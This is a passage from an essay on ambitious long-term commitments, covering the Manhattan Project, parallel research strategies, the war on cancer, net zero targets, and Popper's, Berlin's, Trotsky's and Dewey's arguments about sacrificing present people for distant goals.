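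The plutonium bomb was also saved by a second approach that was already under way. The scientists had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. Tests in 1944 showed that plutonium made in a reactor would start to react too early and fizzle. Since 1943, a small group had been working on a design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and the laboratory reorganised around it within weeks. The scientists tested it in July 1945.

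Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a co-author, who say the Manhattan Project was run very differently from textbook project management, which divides a project into phases and controls each one. They add that experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project worked.

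The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, four times the 1942 estimate, and the two bombs dropped on Japan killed well over 100,000 people. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued and only a few people reconsidered. The project's success doesn't show whether its goal was still worth reaching.

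### When a second path pays for itself

The economist Richard Nelson, who studied parallel research for RAND, argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that it suits projects that seek a large technical advance, where there is serious doubt about which option is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Suppose a goal is worth 1,000 units, each path costs 100 and has a 40 percent chance of working, and the paths succeed or fail independently. A second path helps only if the first fails and the second works, which has a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4), so it adds 240 units on average. A third adds 144, still more than it costs, but a fourth adds only 86.

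It can make sense to fund more paths when each is less likely to succeed. For example, it would be worth paying for four paths if each had a 20 percent chance of success, but only two if each had an 80 percent chance.

A planner could also try the second path only if the first fails. This saves 100 units when the first path works, but if it fails, any success comes late. The last column of the table assumes that a late success is worth 500 instead of 1,000.

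| Plan | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected gain if delay does no harm | Expected gain if delay halves the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 40% | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Two paths at once | 64% | 200 | 440 | 440 |
| Second path only if the first fails | 64% | 160 | 480 | 360 |

In this example, running both at once is better if a delay would lower the value of success by more than 167 units. More generally, running both is better when the loss from delay, multiplied by the chance that the first path fails, exceeds the cost of the second path. In a war against a rival who might get the bomb first, the loss from delay is enormous, so pursuing the five methods of 1942 at once was easy to justify this way.

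Cheap early tests raise the expected gain further. Suppose the planner can spend 10 units per path to learn for certain whether it works, and then 90 to complete one that does. Testing two paths and completing one has an expected gain of 0.64 × 910 − 20, about 562 units, compared with 440 for paying for both in full. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* similarly argues that parallel work can be a very good strategy if the early stages greatly reduce uncertainty. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), Abernathy and Rosenbloom describe the same approach, in which managers continue several lines of work until they can make a clear choice.

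Sometimes every path works but a few are worth far more than the rest. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that in such cases the best number of attempts rises as the cost of each one falls. Suppose nine attempts in ten are worth 10 units, one in ten is worth 1,000, and only the best result counts. If each attempt costs 50 units, the best number is seven, and if the cost falls to 25 units, it rises to fourteen.

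### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon. In December he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners had said that a cure was close and that only money, will and planning were missing. Some hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

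Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that an all-out effort at that point would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Nobody knew what made a cell cancerous. The goal was also vague, because cancer is many diseases with different causes, and no single event would count as conquering it.

The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years, but the cancer death rate kept rising. Adjusted for the ageing of the population, the rate was about 199 deaths per 100,000 Americans a year in the early 1970s. It peaked at 215 in 1991 and did not fall below its early-1970s level until about 2001. By 2022 it was about 142, a third below the peak.

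That fall can't all be credited to the 1971 law. Much of it came from people giving up smoking, which the government had begun to warn against in 1964. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for about 80 percent of the nearly six million American deaths averted from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. Treatment accounted for the rest, more than a million deaths averted, and did much better against some rarer cancers, such as leukaemia in children. The law also funded some of the screening and prevention research.

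Spiegelman was largely right about the order of events. In 1976 researchers showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells, which suggested that cancer can begin when a cell's own genes go wrong. One of the first drugs designed to block the product of such a faulty gene reached American patients in 2001. The campaigners may still have been right to ask for the money, because research into causes was the most urgent step and the law funded some of it. Their mistake was to promise a cure, sometimes by a certain date, when scientists knew only enough to promise to look for one.

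### Net zero by 2050

In 2019 the United Kingdom became the first large economy to legally require net zero by 2050, and many other countries have since adopted similar targets. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as people still emit.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a pathway for the energy sector. The pathway is a backcast, meaning that the agency works backwards from the climate target (Evans, 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief). In the 2021 version, 46 percent of the emission cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were not yet on the market. The IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation* puts the share at about 35 percent in the 2023 version, and the agency repeated that figure in *Innovation in all its forms in spotlight at first Energy Innovation Forum* (2024).

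The unfinished technologies are much better understood than the causes of cancer were in 1971. The IEA says the pathway needs no breakthrough comparable to the discovery of solar cells or batteries. Most of these technologies, such as hydrogen-based steelmaking, already work in a prototype or a demonstration plant, but companies may not be able to make them cheap enough in time. The falling share does not show whether they can, because a technology leaves the "not on the market" group when somebody starts selling it, even if hardly anybody buys it.

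Many energy technologies have stalled after reaching the market. In *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), the IEA reports that about 40 percent of the almost 400 unfinished designs it tracks have moved up at least one stage since 2020. But only 20 percent of the technologies already on sale in 2020 have advanced, and about 115 are now available but little used. In *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding*, the IEA adds that companies have announced new low-emission steel plants equal to about 5 percent of world production, but have made a final decision to invest in only 5 percent of that capacity, or about a quarter of 1 percent of world production.

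Other parts have gone faster than planned. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* finds that in 2025 the world was installing solar panels and batteries at roughly the rate planned for 2030 in the 2021 pathway. Battery prices have fallen by 75 percent in ten years, and the IEA partly credits governments that made clear they wanted electric cars, which led companies to invest in better batteries. The governments' commitment helped to create the path, which fits Wright's view that what people can achieve depends partly on what they think would work. Commitment has not yet done this for steel or carbon capture, where demand depends on buyers paying more for a product that does the same job.

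The agency has meanwhile had to change the pathway. According to the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, warming will now inevitably exceed 1.5 °C, and bringing it back down requires methods of removing carbon dioxide that are expensive and unproven at scale. Energy emissions would have to fall from 38 billion tons in 2024 to about 18 billion in 2035, roughly 6.6 percent a year. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* says this pathway differs sharply from other projections, nearly all of which have emissions peaking between 2030 and 2035. The latest IEA outlook is slightly more optimistic about the peak, which Evans reports may have come in 2025, but it still has the world on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century.

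### Does it help not to know how hard it will be?

Kennedy might not have made his promise if he had known about the fire, and the leaders of the bomb project might have hesitated if they had known it would cost $2 billion. The economist Albert Hirschman thought such ignorance was often useful. In 1967, after studying eleven development projects, he described a "hiding hand" that conceals difficulties from planners. He argued that because people underestimate how inventive they will be in a crisis, it helps that they underestimate the crises too. One of the projects was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that relied on bamboo from nearby forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers brought in other supplies by river and started research on faster-growing plants, which left the mill with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

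Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on about 2,000 public works, including roads, railways and dams. If he was right about the typical project, benefits should usually exceed the forecast by more than costs do, but this was true of only about one project in five. The average project cost about 40 percent more than planned and delivered smaller benefits. They conclude that the same ignorance usually hides low benefits as well as high costs.

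Critics objected that the test compares direct costs and benefits with forecasts, while Hirschman was also interested in slower effects, such as the skills and industries that grow up around a project. One critic, Philipp Lepenies, doubted that the hiding hand was the kind of theory to test with statistics. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, grants that the hiding hand sometimes operates but maintains that Hirschman called it typical, a claim that can be checked with data.

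I would add a different objection → the test does not measure whether ignorance helped.

Suppose a project's planners expect it to cost 100 units and bring in 120, but it costs 150. If it brings in 200 because people found a better use for it, ignorance has produced a gain of 50 that an accurate cost estimate would have prevented. If it brings in 110, ignorance has produced a loss of 40. If one project in five turns out the better way, not knowing the difficulties loses 22 units per project on average. It would produce a net gain only if more than 44 percent of projects turned out well. Projects that would have gone ahead even with accurate forecasts belong in neither group, however far they overran. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's figures don't separate such projects, so they count strongly against relying on the hiding hand but can't show exactly how much harm it does.

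### Why famous successes mislead

People write books about successful commitments and celebrate their anniversaries, but they forget most failures. Suppose governments make 100 such commitments and keep 10. If all 10 successes become famous but only 5 of the 90 failures do, two thirds of the famous cases are successes, even though only one in ten commitments succeeded.

In November 1973, after Arab states cut off oil to the United States, Nixon announced Project Independence, which called for the country to be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. He invoked both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Imports met about 35 percent of American oil demand in 1973 and about 37 percent in 1980.

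The table compares the four larger commitments on features that people could have checked early on.

| Commitment | Basic science settled at the start? | Clear test of success? | Several paths? | Early feedback? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Three compared, one built | Test flights | Reached in 1969 |
| Atomic bomb | Mostly | Yes | Five methods, two designs | Laboratory tests and pilot plants | Reached in 1945 |
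| Conquest of cancer | No | No | Many | Slow, often taking years | Death rate rose for 20 years, then fell by a third |
| Net zero by 2050 | Mostly | Yes | Many | Yearly emissions figures | Undecided |

Having several paths does not explain the difference, since cancer researchers had many. Parallel research is useful when people can tell early which paths are failing, but cancer researchers often needed years to learn whether a treatment prolonged lives. Settled science and a clear test of success seem more important, but four cases can't establish that, especially when the outcomes of three are well known.

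Project Independence failed even though it had settled science and a clear test of success. It depended on millions of drivers and many companies, whereas NASA and the Manhattan Project could each hire the people they needed and tell them what to build. Net zero is more like Project Independence in this respect, because steelmakers, households and nearly 200 governments have to take the remaining steps, and most of them can refuse.

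## What may a distant goal demand of people living now?

Governments could compel steelmakers and households to take their steps towards net zero. But even a government that is likely to succeed may lack the right to do that, because a risk that is reasonable to take for oneself may be unreasonable to impose on others.

Suppose someone gives up 10 units for a 5 percent chance of gaining 300. The expected gain is 15, so the bet is worth taking, and the person who might lose chose to take it. Now suppose a government takes 10 units from each of 100 people for a 5 percent chance that 100 people in the next century will each gain 300. The arithmetic is the same, but the people who give up the units did not choose the bet and cannot gain from it, and there is a 95 percent chance that nobody will.

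### Popper's case against utopian engineering

Popper argued that nobody can predict history, and also that nobody should try to redesign a whole society. In a 1940 lecture, reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022), he criticized *utopian engineering*, his name for the view that a rational politician must first settle what the ideal society looks like and then work out how to reach it. He did not claim that ideals are always out of reach, and he pointed out that people had once declared it impossible to suppress crime within a state.

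Popper's moral objection is that every generation has a claim on the others not to be made unhappy where this can be avoided, though perhaps not a claim to be made happy, since there may be no way to do that. He adds in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, that neither a greater promised happiness nor a larger number of future beneficiaries improves the case for making one generation miserable. Strong longtermists could not accept this as a general rule, because their case depends on the number of future people. Popper also points out that the reasoning for sacrificing one generation would require each later generation to sacrifice itself for the next.

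Popper also objected that nobody can learn from changing everything at once. If a government changes one institution and conditions get worse, it knows which change to examine. If it changes ten, and each may have helped or harmed, there are 1,024 possible combinations of effects, and one overall result can't show which occurred. The planners then have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

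Popper also thought that utopian engineering leads to coercion, because rebuilding a society takes longer than a lifetime and people change their minds. Suppose a plan takes five generations, and at each of the four handovers there is an 80 percent chance that the new generation still wants the same end state. The chance that all four do is 41 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would require a chance of almost 99 percent at each handover. People rarely agree that reliably unless somebody silences those who disagree. Dahrendorf, a German-British sociologist, likewise held that a utopia is a complete alternative to the existing society and therefore a closed one, however benevolent its founders.

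Silencing people also deprives planners of information. The 1940 lecture explains that a ruler who suppresses unreasonable complaints will suppress reasonable ones too, and so cannot find out whether the measures are working. Soviet planners had this problem even with furniture. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) describes how they judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, and by 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was complaining of chandeliers heavy enough to pull down ceilings. The same habits were deadly in farming. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, forcing peasants into collective farms caused a steep fall in production and some 10 million deaths, from starvation and from the killing of peasants who resisted.

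Yet when Popper wrote his main books on politics, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He later changed his mind, but if he could misclassify the best-known example of his time, other people will also find it hard to tell piecemeal from utopian engineering. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper treats social engineering as a technical choice of means, although people must also judge ends to tell a sensible reform from a utopian one. Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that he can't explain how people could judge ends rationally.

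### One institution at a time

Popper's alternative is *piecemeal engineering*. Reformers look for the worst existing evils, change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and correct it when it goes wrong. Mistakes do limited damage. Agreement is also easier, because people who suffer can say what is wrong, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them.

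Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, reads Popper's piecemeal engineering as conservative and anti-revolutionary. It does rule out revolution, but Popper had ambitious aims, including a minimum income for everyone and an international police force. He also accepted some large plans. He says a mechanical engineer can design a whole factory on paper because of what people learned from many small improvements to earlier ones.

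Alexander makes a more serious criticism. He thinks Popper offers a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything, when many problems come in connected groups. Solving one alone can make another worse, as Barrett argued and as the town with the polluting factory showed. Alexander would change the connected institutions together and accept that conditions may get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's Labour government in Britain after the Second World War.

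The British example shows that reforms can be large without being utopian in Popper's sense. Voters elected Attlee's government in 1945, and it created the National Health Service and nationalised coal, railways and steel before they removed it in 1951. The next government kept the health service and sold most of the steel industry back to private owners. Popper thought the basic problem of politics was how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, and he valued democracy because it lets people remove such rulers without bloodshed. By that standard, how many institutions a government changes at once matters less than whether people can still reverse the changes.

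Popper's method gives clearer evidence about each reform, but that evidence would mislead the factory town, which would have to test its two reforms together. Alexander says the expected benefit justifies the decline and that people must be willing to bear the loss, but those who live through the decline may die before the benefit arrives.

### A certain sacrifice for an uncertain ideal

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that people who kill to bring about a perfect society can be sure only of the deaths, since nobody has seen the society. He credited the 19th-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen with an early version of this point.

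Berlin also explained why such sacrifices have no natural limit. If the end state would make everyone happy forever, no sacrifice seems too great. In expected value terms, someone who assigns infinite value to the ideal can justify any sacrifice, because even a one in a million chance of infinite value has infinite expected value. Berlin thought the mistake lay in the idea of perfection, because genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, so no society can fully realise them all.

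A plan can be justified even when its sacrifices are certain and its benefit is not. People pay for a sea wall, for example, although the flood it guards against may never come. Berlin's argument is strongest when the loss can't be compensated, as with a life, and the promised benefit rests on an untested conviction. He did not rule out drastic action in desperate situations, but he asked people who take it to remember that they may be mistaken.

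### Marx's confidence about the end

In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Marx described the tendencies of capitalism as working "with iron necessity towards inevitable results", but he said very little about the society that would follow. When a reviewer criticized him for this, he used the *Afterword to the Second German Edition* (1873) to mock the idea of writing recipes for the "cook-shops of the future".

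Other socialists had written many such recipes. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, Leopold mentions Charles Fourier's hour-by-hour work schedules for members of his ideal community, and Robert Owen's divorce procedures, including cooling-off periods. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels wanted a thorough account of what was wrong with capitalism, but objected to any detailed account of its replacement. Engels thought socialists could say that the division between town and country would disappear, but that it was utopian to say how.

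Leopold finds three reasons for this in their writings: that plans are undemocratic because they take decisions away from the people who will live under them, that they require knowledge nobody can have, and that they are unnecessary. He does not think any of these justifies rejecting plans altogether.

The democratic reason is the most attractive, but a description of the new society restricts later generations only if somebody enforces it. Refusing to give one also harms democracy, because workers asked to risk their lives in a revolution could not judge whether it was worth the risk without some idea of how the new society would feed them or how they could dismiss its leaders. The claim that plans are unnecessary depends on the belief that the arrangements will emerge in the course of history. *The Politics of Democracy*, an essay in the American magazine *Partisan Review*, reports Popper's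 charge that this belief led Marx to discourage research into how to build institutions. *The Future of Socialism* (1947), from the same magazine, adds that Marx and Engels refused to think about the transition between the revolution and the perfect state.

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, had to invent that transition as they went. They seized grain from the peasants, then in 1921 let them sell it, and from 1929 forced them into collective farms. All three policies served the same distant goal, so knowing the goal did not help people choose among them.

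### Trotsky and Dewey on means

Critics charged that communists would do anything to reach their goal. Leon Trotsky, the former Red Army leader whom Stalin had exiled, answered in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938) that only an end can justify a means, and that the end needs a justification too. He thought an end was justified if it increased people's power over nature and abolished their power over one another. The permissible means were those that "really" lead to such an end.

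Trotsky rejected staged trials, lies to the workers, worship of leaders, and attempts to make the masses happy without their participation. He objected to assassinating officials mainly because it did not work. He quoted the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle, who wrote that path and goal are so closely interwoven that "a different path gives rise to a different goal". This matters for anyone who plans to settle the path later, since a party that wins power through a secret police force, for example, is likely to govern with one.

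The American philosopher John Dewey agreed with more of this view than Trotsky's other critics did. In *John Dewey on Their Morals and Ours* (1938), he accepted that only consequences can justify a means. But he pointed out that "end" can mean either the results people actually produce or the *end-in-view*, the idea of a result that guides them, as the idea of a house guides a builder. Sincerely believing that a means will produce the end-in-view does not show that it will. Anyone who judges means by their consequences therefore has to examine everything each possible means is likely to bring about.

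Dewey thought Trotsky failed to do this because Trotsky deduced his rule of conduct from the class struggle, which he called the "law of all laws". Dewey compares this to a physician who deduces the only possible route to health from one law of biology and sees no need for further study. Even if class struggle were the law of history, it would not follow that it leads to liberation. The law also would not determine which of the many ways to carry on that struggle to choose. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* reads Dewey as objecting mainly to this deduction, rather than to the relation of means to ends as such.

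*Our Morals and Theirs* (Price, 2020) concludes that neither Dewey nor Trotsky believed in final ends, since both saw every end as a means to something further. This shared view makes Dewey's objection harder for Trotsky to escape. In March 1921 the Red Army, under Trotsky's command, crushed a rebellion by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base who were demanding free elections to the workers' councils. By his own later standard, he should not have set one part of the working class against another. He could reply that the rebellion endangered the revolution, but that is a claim about consequences, so he would need evidence about the danger and the effects of using the army against critics.

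Dewey asks people to trace consequences only as far as humanly possible, which may not be far on a path nobody has taken.

### Refusing to act also burdens people

Someone who blocks a change also makes a choice for others. Suppose each person alive today could give up 10 units to prevent a 60 percent chance that each person living in 80 years will lose 50. Doing nothing saves people today 10 units each but leaves their successors with an expected loss of 30 each. The successors have no more say in that bet than Soviet peasants had in the one imposed on them.

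Popper's principles do not excuse people living now in this example. He says nobody may balance one person's misery against another's happiness, but here both sides face losses. He also says all generations have an equal right to consideration, although he thinks our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. But his method suits future harms badly, because it starts from evils that people already experience and can complain about, and people who do not yet exist can't complain. If the harm builds up slowly, as with greenhouse gases, the complaints may come too late for small corrections.

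One way to represent people not yet born is to appoint someone to speak for them. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews whether public bodies are considering the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot overturn those decisions. However, people not yet born cannot contradict anyone who claims to speak for them, so almost any policy can be defended in their name. A claim made on their behalf deserves more weight when it names a particular harm and explains how present choices would cause it.

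### A direction without a full map

Wright wanted to keep the ambition of socialism without Marx's prediction or a central plan. He proposed that reformers use a compass instead of a road map. They would ask whether a change gives ordinary people more power over the economy and the state, without describing the final society, and look for institutions that already do this. He called such institutions "real utopias". His examples included worker-owned companies, Wikipedia, and the assemblies in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where from 1989 residents helped decide how the city spent its investment budget.

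This addresses much of what Popper feared, because an assembly that works badly can close without bringing down the rest of society. It also gives people a working example to examine before they make sacrifices for more of the same, which Marx's workers lacked. But a compass shows only the direction, not whether the next step crosses a valley like the one in the factory town, or whether an institution that works in one city would work across a country. Porto Alegre's government suspended the assemblies in 2017, so even a successful example may depend on who holds power.

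### When may people impose the costs?

None of these writers listed conditions, but one can derive several from their arguments. The simplest is consent. Trotsky's rule against making the masses happy without their participation points to it, as does Engels's wish to leave later generations free to decide. But requiring unanimous consent would stop almost any plan. If 100 people are each independently 99 percent likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is 37 percent. A workable substitute is accountability, which means that the people who bear the burden must be able to find out what is happening, object to it and remove those in charge.

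A majority can still vote to ruin a minority, so there must also be limits on the harm it can do. Popper would not trade one person's misery for another's happiness, and Berlin thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. In practice, limiting harm often means compensating people for it. When Germany passed a law in 2020 to stop burning coal, it promised up to €40 billion to the mining regions. Trotsky would not have accepted any fixed limit, because he thought moral absolutes were useless in a civil war.

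Popper's main worry was that planners would be wrong and unable to stop, which is a reason to keep policies reversible. But reversibility can conflict with the goal, because few investors will build a steel plant meant to last 30 years if the promised support may end after the next election. A government can partly solve this by guaranteeing payments to plants already built while remaining free to stop supporting new ones.

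The more a plan would burden people, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A trial in one district improves the decision and limits what people can lose. If they would lose 400 units under the whole plan and 4 in the trial, they lose only 4 when the plan fails its trial. The district bears that risk for everyone else, so the government should look for volunteers or pay compensation.

| Condition | Soviet collective farms, from 1929 | British reforms, 1945–51 | Net zero by 2050 |
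|---|---|---|---|
| Could those who paid remove those in charge? | No | Yes, and they did | Yes in democracies, but future people have no vote |
| Did anything limit the harm? | No, officials took grain from starving districts | Owners of nationalised industries received compensation | Varies by country |
| Could people undo it? | Not the deaths | Mostly | Laws yes, closed industries with difficulty |
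| Was there evidence first? | Little | Some, from a wartime emergency hospital service | Strong for solar power, weak for large-scale carbon removal |

The conditions can conflict when the effects of delay can't be undone. If a government waits for a trial of carbon removal, the warming it hoped to avoid may happen in the meantime. Popper would probably still ask for the trial, while someone who gives future people equal weight might act before the results are in. Even then, the government can start with those measures that might work and whose failure would cost people money they can earn back.
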